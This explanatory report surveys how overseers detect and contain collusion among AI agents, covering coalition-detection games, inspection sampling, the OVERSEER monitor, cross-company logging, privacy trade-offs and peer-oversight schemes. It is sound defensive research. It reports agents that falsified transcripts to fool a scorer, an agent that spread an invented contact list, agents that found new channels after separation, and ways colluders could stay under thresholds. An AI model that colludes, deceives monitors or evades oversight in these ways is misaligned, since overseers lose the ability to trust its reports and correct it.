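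In another of their games, two agents chose how much to produce, and each agent's profit per unit fell as total output rose. Both started at 5 units and earned 25. One then cut its output to 4, and by the fifth round both produced 3.75 and earned about 28. Yao and colleagues calculated that by then each agent was acting as if the other's profit mattered as much as its own. In coalition structure learning, members of a coalition act the same way, so an overseer could have taken these two agents for secret partners.

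Presenting each game as a single round might reduce such false alarms, but agents that noticed the games were part of a series could start to cooperate anyway. The overseer could instead use a fresh copy of each agent for every game. This would not detect a secret agreement that the agents kept in a memory the fresh copies lacked.

The test may also miss real partners. In the 2025 game, B gives up its point only if it values A's gain more than half as much as its own, so a loosely committed partner would refuse. A generous agent might also give up the point for anyone. An overseer could identify generous agents by offering them the same choice with an agent known to be independent, but this wouldn't reveal the loosely committed partners. Some colluders also play badly, such as the Kimi K2 pairs in Nakamura and colleagues' experiments.

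Random mistakes are a serious problem when the overseer sees only whether anyone departed. If each of 1,000 independent agents had a 1% chance of departing by mistake, almost every game involving all of them would look like evidence of a coalition. Seeing who departed helps, because the overseer can then repeat the choice for that agent alone. Both papers leave imperfectly rational agents to future work.

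The methods also assume that coalitions stay the same throughout the test. Kulkarni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Coalition Structure Detection in Natural Language-based Interactions*, studied 140 online games of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate privately before moving at the same time. The players were people who could renegotiate every round and make deals with several others at once. A program detected 11,008 agreements, of which the players kept 8,344, or 76%. These counts are rough. In a hand-labelled sample, only 63% of the agreements the program detected were real, and it missed about half of the real ones.

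If language-model agents behave similarly, a single division into coalitions may not describe them well. For example, if B has one deal with A and another with C, Iterative Grouping could put all three in one coalition even if A and C have no deal. A faster method would help when coalitions change, since at one round a minute, 13,000 games take nine days and 11 rounds take 11 minutes.

Agents that suspect a test could follow the default. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two partners would give up only four points between them to stay hidden. Some agents in the Hugging Face incident altered their transcripts because they thought a scorer would read them, which is evidence that agents adapt to checks they expect. Auctions make the test look like ordinary business, but unusual reserve prices could give it away. Raising the stakes would force agents to give up more to hide, but it would also increase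 the reward for actual collusion.

### Choosing whom to inspect

An overseer may be able to inspect only a few agents closely, for instance by reading their full transcripts. Suppose 5 of 1,000 agents are colluding and the overseer can inspect ten agents a day. Ten agents chosen at random would include a colluder only about 5% of the time. Suppose a quick check, such as a scan of the message log, flags four of the colluders and about 20 (2%) of the other agents. Inspecting ten of these 24 at random would find at least one colluder about 91% of the time.

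A short check would also reduce the number of games. Iterative Grouping needs at most about 182 games for 24 agents. If the agents behaved as the theory predicts, the overseer could find the fifth colluder within another dozen games by testing one of the four known colluders against all the unflagged agents, then repeatedly halving the list.

An overseer that inspects only flagged agents will never find a team with no flagged members. Using two of its ten daily inspections on random agents would lower its chance of catching the flagged team on a given day from 91% to 83%. It would also give the overseer about a 1% chance each day of inspecting a member of a completely unflagged team of five, or 63% over 100 days. Random inspections are therefore more useful against a team that operates for months than against an attack that lasts a week.

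### Asking for reports or overhearing messages

An overseer must also choose between making agents report what they are doing and inferring it from the messages they already send one another. *Monitoring Teams by Overhearing* (Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) is an early, detailed account of this choice. Its system, OVERSEER, monitored a team of 11 to 20 software agents, including helicopter pilots and a route planner, in a simulated evacuation of civilians. These agents long predate language models.

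| Source of information | Messages from 11 agents in a 15-minute run |
|---|---|
| Reports at regular intervals | about 50,000 |
| Reports when an agent starts or finishes a step | about 2,000 |
| Routine messages between agents | about 100 |

Overhearing created no extra traffic and required no changes to the agents, which several laboratories had already deployed. But agents changed what they were doing about 20 times for every message, so OVERSEER had to infer most of the changes.

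OVERSEER did this using the team's plan, which listed about 40 joint steps, their possible order and the subteam responsible for each. If one transport helicopter announced that it had started its transport step, OVERSEER inferred that the other transport helicopters had started too. Because the plan paired this step with an escort step, OVERSEER also inferred that the escorts had begun theirs. These inferences greatly reduced the number of possibilities. Eleven agents that could each be at any of 40 steps would have about 4 × 10¹⁷ combinations, while a team that always moved together would have 40.

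OVERSEER could also use silence as evidence, because it had learned from earlier runs which steps the team usually announced. Suppose a flight takes a minute on average. OVERSEER's model of step lengths then gives a 63% chance that the flight has ended within one minute. If the team announces the end of every flight and OVERSEER receives 90% of these messages, hearing nothing lowers that chance to about 15%.

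Kaminka and colleagues compared OVERSEER's best guess with the team's actual state 22 to 45 times in each of ten runs. When OVERSEER treated the agents as independent and used their own messages and typical step lengths, it was right less than 4% of the time. When it used information about the team and the expected messages, its accuracy averaged 84% and ranged from 72% to 97%. Removing a random 10% of messages reduced its accuracy by less than eight percentage points in two of the three runs tested and by slightly more than ten in the third.

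Five people new to the task received the same messages, the plan and the average step lengths, and had unlimited time. They averaged about 60% over three runs, well below OVERSEER. A human expert, Kaminka, did worse than OVERSEER in two of those runs and much better in the third. Kaminka had helped build the system and already knew these runs, so this comparison is weak evidence of how other experts would perform.

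OVERSEER's message predictions were less reliable when agents crashed, because it had learned them from successful runs. It also assumed that agents were truthful and wouldn't try to block it from intercepting their messages. Kaminka and colleagues considered this reasonable because the team's own operator ran the monitor. OVERSEER can track a known team efficiently, but it isn't designed to find a secret one. Its most efficient version can't represent two members of a subteam working on different joint plans, though extra checks can detect some disagreements. Two helicopters that secretly abandoned the mission could go unnoticed if they kept sending the expected messages.

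## Collecting records across organisations and acting on what they show

In OVERSEER, the same operator ran the monitor and the agents, so the monitor could observe the whole team. When agents belong to different companies, each company usually holds only part of the record. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no common rules. An overseer has the most records and control in the first situation and the least in the third.

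### Who can see what

| Party | What it can usually see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Inputs and outputs of the models it runs for customers | Agents on other developers' models, or on copies of its own open-weight models |
| Deploying firm | Its own agents' instructions, transcripts and messages | Other firms' instructions, and messages between their agents |
| Platform | Every participant's actions on the platform | Agents' instructions, reasoning and contacts elsewhere |
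| Network host | Which addresses connect to its servers, when, and how much data they exchange | Encrypted content, unless it decrypts the traffic, and connections through other hosts |
| Regulator | What companies report, and what it can legally demand | Anything that nobody noticed or recorded |

Suppose three firms deploy the six agents from the first table, with the first running A and D, the second B and E, and the third C and F. The first firm's log contains 44 of the 65 messages but lacks the 11 between B and C and the 10 between E and F, so the firm can't tell that its agents belong to two triangles. The other firms' logs contain 47 and 39 messages, and neither contains a complete triangle. Any two firms could recover the whole graph by combining their logs, because no message passed between two agents of the same firm.

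Reid and colleagues call this problem the population-scale monitoring gap, in which a firm can see everything its own agents do and still miss the pattern they are part of. They cite a risk assessment that found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions in Moltbook posts that other agents would read. If an agent followed such an instruction, its owner might notice only one unexpected request to a website, while the platform could see that one account had posted 60 copies of the same attack.

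Firms may also have little reason to share monitoring data. Pricing agents can learn, without exchanging messages, that competitors tend to follow a price rise, and sellers then profit at their customers' expense. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three sellers after those sellers adopted pricing algorithms. The framework therefore recommends that a marketplace's terms require sellers to share monitoring data, and that the marketplace itself look for prices that move together.

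### Tracing an agent to a responsible party

Identifying the agent that caused an outcome is a different problem from identifying who is answerable for that agent. An investigator may be unable to identify the agent because the record is incomplete, because the decisive step is hard to find in a complete record, or because many reasonable actions combined to cause the harm and no single step was decisive. Better logs would not help in the last case, where Reid and colleagues say an investigator can attribute the outcome only to the participating agents together.

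The second problem arises when several people's agents share one account, when an agent serves several people and its log doesn't record who requested each task, or when nothing links the agent to an owner. For example, the German wiki's public record did not name the customer behind the agents.

Reid and colleagues propose a shared identity system and a shared log to trace agents across companies. Each company would cryptographically sign the entries it contributes, so others could verify which company vouched for each one. A signature wouldn't prove that the recorded action happened, because a company could unknowingly sign a false entry like those that agents wrote in the Hugging Face incident.

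Technical standards for agent credentials exist, but no widely trusted organisation issues such credentials on the open internet. A commercial platform can identify its own agents, but an agent run on someone's home computer has no comparable issuer. Without a trusted issuer, an agent with a bad reputation can return under a new name, or use several names to recommend itself. Credentials are also hard to withdraw without a central provider, so current systems rely on ones that expire quickly, which is awkward for agents that run for months.

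### What a usable log contains

Existing logs record each agent's own activity more consistently than the links between agents. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a review of 90 studies, warns that later analysis can't reliably recover what a log left out. Besides recording both ends of an exchange, logs need to show that the two entries belong to the same exchange. Otherwise, if agent A's log shows a file sent at 10:02 and agent B's shows one received at 10:03, these may be two different files.

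For finding groups, a log would need at least these fields:

| Field | What it helps an overseer establish |
|---|---|
| Persistent identity of each running agent, and its owner | Whether three names belong to three agents or to one |
| Parent task, and the agent that assigned it | Whether two agents act alike because they received the same instructions |
| Sender, receiver and message identifier | Whether two companies' entries describe the same message |
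| Time, from synchronised clocks | Which agent acted first |
| Shared files, pages and tools that the agent read or changed | Whether agents influenced one another without a direct message |
| Permissions at the time | Whether the operator had allowed the agents to work together |

An incident in AI Village, a long-running experiment with agents from several developers, illustrates the need to record shared resources. In mid-2025, an agent running on OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked a Claude Sonnet agent to look up the list, and that agent created an empty file with a name suggesting the list existed. According to Reid and colleagues, every agent that later came across the file took it as proof. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although humans repeatedly told them it did not exist. A message log would have shown several agents pursuing the same strange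 goal, but the agents picked up the false belief partly from the file.

The log should include reading as well as writing, which DseWiki's edit history did not.

Most logging tools work inside the software that runs the agent. They can record the agent's task and instructions, but they often depend on one framework. A few tools observe from outside. AgentSight, for example, monitors an agent's encrypted connections and its effects on the operating system without changing the agent's program. Outside records contain less context, so someone has to work out which task each event belonged to. With both kinds of record, an overseer could check a suspicious transcript against a record the agent could not edit.

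### The cost of keeping and reading records

The text of interactions takes up little storage. The 1.5-gigabyte Moltbook release contains 3.8 million posts and comments, or about 400 bytes each. At that size, 10,000 agents each logging 1,000 events a day would produce 4 gigabytes a day, or about 1.5 terabytes a year.

Full transcripts take more space, but reading them still costs more than storing them. If each of the roughly 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face investigation had five million tokens, at about four bytes each, they would occupy 26 gigabytes. Storing them would cost about 50 cents a month, at an assumed monthly price of two cents per gigabyte. The investigation, which had a language model read them, used about $400,000 of computing credits.

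False alarms take up human time. If each of the 1,089 alarms in the earlier example took 20 minutes to review, one person would need about 45 eight-hour days, or four hours for every colluding group found. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would reduce the work to about eight days.

Reviewers who fall behind may start approving actions without examining them. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer, and slowing or pausing low-priority agents when the queue exceeds that limit. They also suggest planting known failures among the cases to measure how many the reviewers catch. Low-risk actions that are easy to reverse can go to automated checks. These checks suit individual actions better than groups, because colluding agents could divide a harmful plan into steps that each look harmless.

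*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* proposes removing log fields one at a time to test which ones an analysis needs. It also suggests recording more detail once something looks suspicious. That would save money, but the detailed record might start only after the agents had formed a group.

### What contact records reveal about users

A log can expose users even if it contains none of their messages. *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity* (Dangol, 2026) examined the public registry of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. The registry listed 1,424 distinct endpoints, or internet addresses where a service accepts connections. Connections to 42% of these endpoints went through the network of one provider, Cloudflare. Three providers handled connections to 75% of them, and ten handled connections to 92%.

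These figures count addresses, not traffic, and an agent's connection to a tool is not a message to another agent. A provider also sees only the connections that reach the services it fronts. Still, Cloudflare could in principle notice that agents from several companies had started using the same obscure tool within minutes of one another, which none of those companies could see in its own log.

Dangol tested what such an observer could infer about nine types of workflow, built from sample agents that gave one another tasks through a protocol called A2A. A classifier given only the identifiers, times, sizes and directions of messages recognised the type of workflow correctly 67% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. From the first 30% of a workflow, it was right 37% of the time. But it did no better than chance on arrangements of agents that were not in its training data, so an observer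 would need examples of an activity to recognise it.

An overseer could use the same information to choose which agents to inspect without reading everyone's messages, but a competitor could use it to learn about a company's plans. In one of Dangol's examples, an agent contacts a service that checks people against sanctions lists, then services that settle payments and review contracts, which suggests that someone is arranging an international deal. In a laboratory test, an observer predicted which item an agent would bid for and placed its own bid first. It won nearly every valuable round, compared with 17% for an observer that guessed. The test made this easy by giving each item to whoever asked first.

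Hiding the contacts would protect users but make groups harder to find. On the nine workflows, the classifier's performance fell to chance when agents sent fixed-size messages on a fixed schedule and used a new identifier for each interaction. Neither measure was enough alone. In a separate live test, fixed sizes and timing slowed a workflow from 0.26 to 1.62 seconds and increased its bandwidth use nearly fivefold. New identifiers also conflict with the persistent identity that a monitor needs.

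One compromise would be to use changing identifiers on the network and give a trusted monitor the key that links them. Outsiders would learn less, but the monitor would hold a very sensitive record, which would need strict limits on access and retention.

Companies could also share summaries. Reid and colleagues describe a 2025 trial by Swift, the bank messaging network, in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. Whether summaries can reveal groups depends on what they include. If the three firms in the six-agent example shared only each agent's total number of messages, they would see six totals between 18 and 25 and could not find the triangles.

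### How sure an overseer needs to be

An overseer that suspects a group can inspect it more closely, limit its activity, separate its members or suspend them. A response is better than doing nothing if

probability of collusion × benefit if the group is colluding > probability of innocence × cost if it is innocent.

The minimum probability is therefore the cost divided by the sum of the cost and the benefit. The values below are invented to show how the calculation works.

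| Response | Benefit if colluding | Cost if innocent | Minimum probability of collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer inspection | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| Rate limit | 60 | 10 | 14% |
| Separation | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Suspension | 100 | 150 | 60% |

With these values, an alarm from the monitor that was right 8% of the time would justify only closer inspection. If a lower false-alarm rate raised that figure to 47%, a rate limit or separation would also be worthwhile. Suspension would need more evidence, such as confirmation by a second monitor whose mistakes are independent of the first's. The thresholds change with the stakes, since suspending a few agents that compare prices would do little harm, but suspending agents that keep a hospital supplied could be dangerous.

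**Closer inspection** requires the least certainty because a mistake mainly wastes reviewers' time and sacrifices some privacy. An overseer with too many suspects to inspect them all can use the inspection strategies described earlier.

**Rate limits** give the overseer time to investigate. Reid and colleagues suggest delaying transactions before they become final, and automatic limits that tighten as activity passes successive thresholds. They recommend keeping the thresholds for shared resources secret so that agents can't stay just below them. An overseer can limit all agents without first identifying a suspected group, but this slows innocent agents too and does little against a harmful plan that needs only a few actions.

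**Separation** means blocking a channel, assigning agents to different tasks or making them communicate through a monitored service. It also tests whether the agents depended on their messages, though agents that agreed on a plan earlier may keep acting together. Separated agents may also find another channel, as OpenAI's agents did after the company rebuilt its software store.

A milder form of separation is to have a program reword the messages agents send each other. According to Reid and colleagues, this can block many hidden signals, but not all. It could not stop pricing agents that coordinate only by watching one another's prices.

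**Suspension** requires the strongest evidence, and the overseer has to know which agents and services it will affect. If the suspended agent has started other agents to work for it, they may keep running after it stops. Reid and colleagues recommend that a shutdown command also stop these agents, and that every agent have a time limit in case the command fails. A platform can remove an agent only from its own service. AI Village eventually banned o3, which had spread false information for months, but the ban had no effect elsewhere.

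In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, a marketplace automatically suspends sellers' agents after their prices rise together. By the reasoning above, this is too strong a response to that evidence alone. The sellers could all have raised prices because their suppliers did, and suspension could make an innocent seller lose a day's business. The marketplace could first delay further price rises and compare the sellers' costs. Immediate suspension makes more sense when waiting could cause serious harm, as when agents are breaking into another company's servers.

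### Dividing decisions so that no small group can cause harm

An overseer can also reduce the damage from collusion without identifying the colluding agents. In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) study how to divide control over a sequence of decisions. They count an agent as responsible for a harmful outcome if the agent could at some point have guaranteed safety, whatever the others did. An arrangement has k-oversight if each possible harmful outcome has at least k responsible agents.

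Their main example has six factories and three lakes. Each factory must dump one load of waste into either of two lakes, in order from F1 to F6. F4, F5 and F6 have the same choices of lake as F1, F2 and F3. The fish in a lake die if it receives four loads. Three agents control the factories:

| Agent | First decision | Second decision |
|---|---|---|
| Red | F1 | F4 |
| Amber | F2 | F5 |
| Green | F3 | F6 |

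If each lake has one load after the first three decisions, the fish are safe, because only two of the remaining factories can reach any given lake. Otherwise, one lake has two loads, another has one and the third has none. The fish then die only if both remaining factories next to the lake with two loads use it. Different agents control those factories, so either agent can save the fish by choosing the other lake. The arrangement therefore has two-oversight, and no single agent can kill the fish if the others act to prevent it.

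Two colluding agents can still cause the harm. For example, Red and Green control all four factories around one lake and can send every load there. Protecting against any group of k colluding agents requires (k + 1)-oversight, so that at least one agent outside the group always has a chance to stop the harm.

Mohsen and Naumov prove that whenever k-oversight is possible, k agents are enough to provide it. In the example, one agent could control the first three factories and another the last three. Their algorithm checks whether a suitable division of control exists and constructs one if it does. Its running time grows manageably with the number of possible decision points. With only three factories and a limit of one load per lake, for example, no division of control provides two-oversight.

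The method guarantees only that another agent is able to prevent harm. That agent must also notice the danger and act. If all the agents are copies of one model, they may make the same mistake or accept the same bad argument. Two agents with the same owner may also be one decision-maker in practice, so the method depends on reliable identities.

Peer oversight also requires a complete description of the possible decisions and of which outcomes are harmful. A company could write one for a payment that several agents must approve, but could hardly write one for agents browsing the open web. Larger colluding groups require more oversight, so protecting against the 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack would require 701-oversight. Peer oversight is therefore most useful for a few important decisions, such as releasing money or changing access rights, where the overseer can limit how many agents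 take part.

### Current requirements and commitments

Requirements for recording agents' actions are more developed than arrangements for monitoring groups of agents across companies. According to Reid and colleagues, AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires logging the full chain of an agent's actions. It also discusses a tamper-evident log for agents that act for different people within one organisation. Reid and colleagues propose extending this idea to several organisations, but the standard does not require that.

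They present most group-level duties as terms that companies sharing an environment should write into their agreements. These terms would require participants to share monitoring data, report incidents to one another and test their agents together. The framework imposes no legal duties. On the open internet, nobody has the authority to set such terms for everyone, and Reid and colleagues say no infrastructure exists there for monitoring whole populations. It is unclear what legal protection a platform would have if it stopped other companies' agents to contain a spreading failure.

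Incident reporting fills part of the gap. Public databases mostly record known harms, so they miss many failures that companies find and contain internally. The reporting framework OpenAI published in September 2026 could reveal more of these cases. But a company can report only what it has noticed, and OpenAI was slow to link its agents to the Hugging Face attack.
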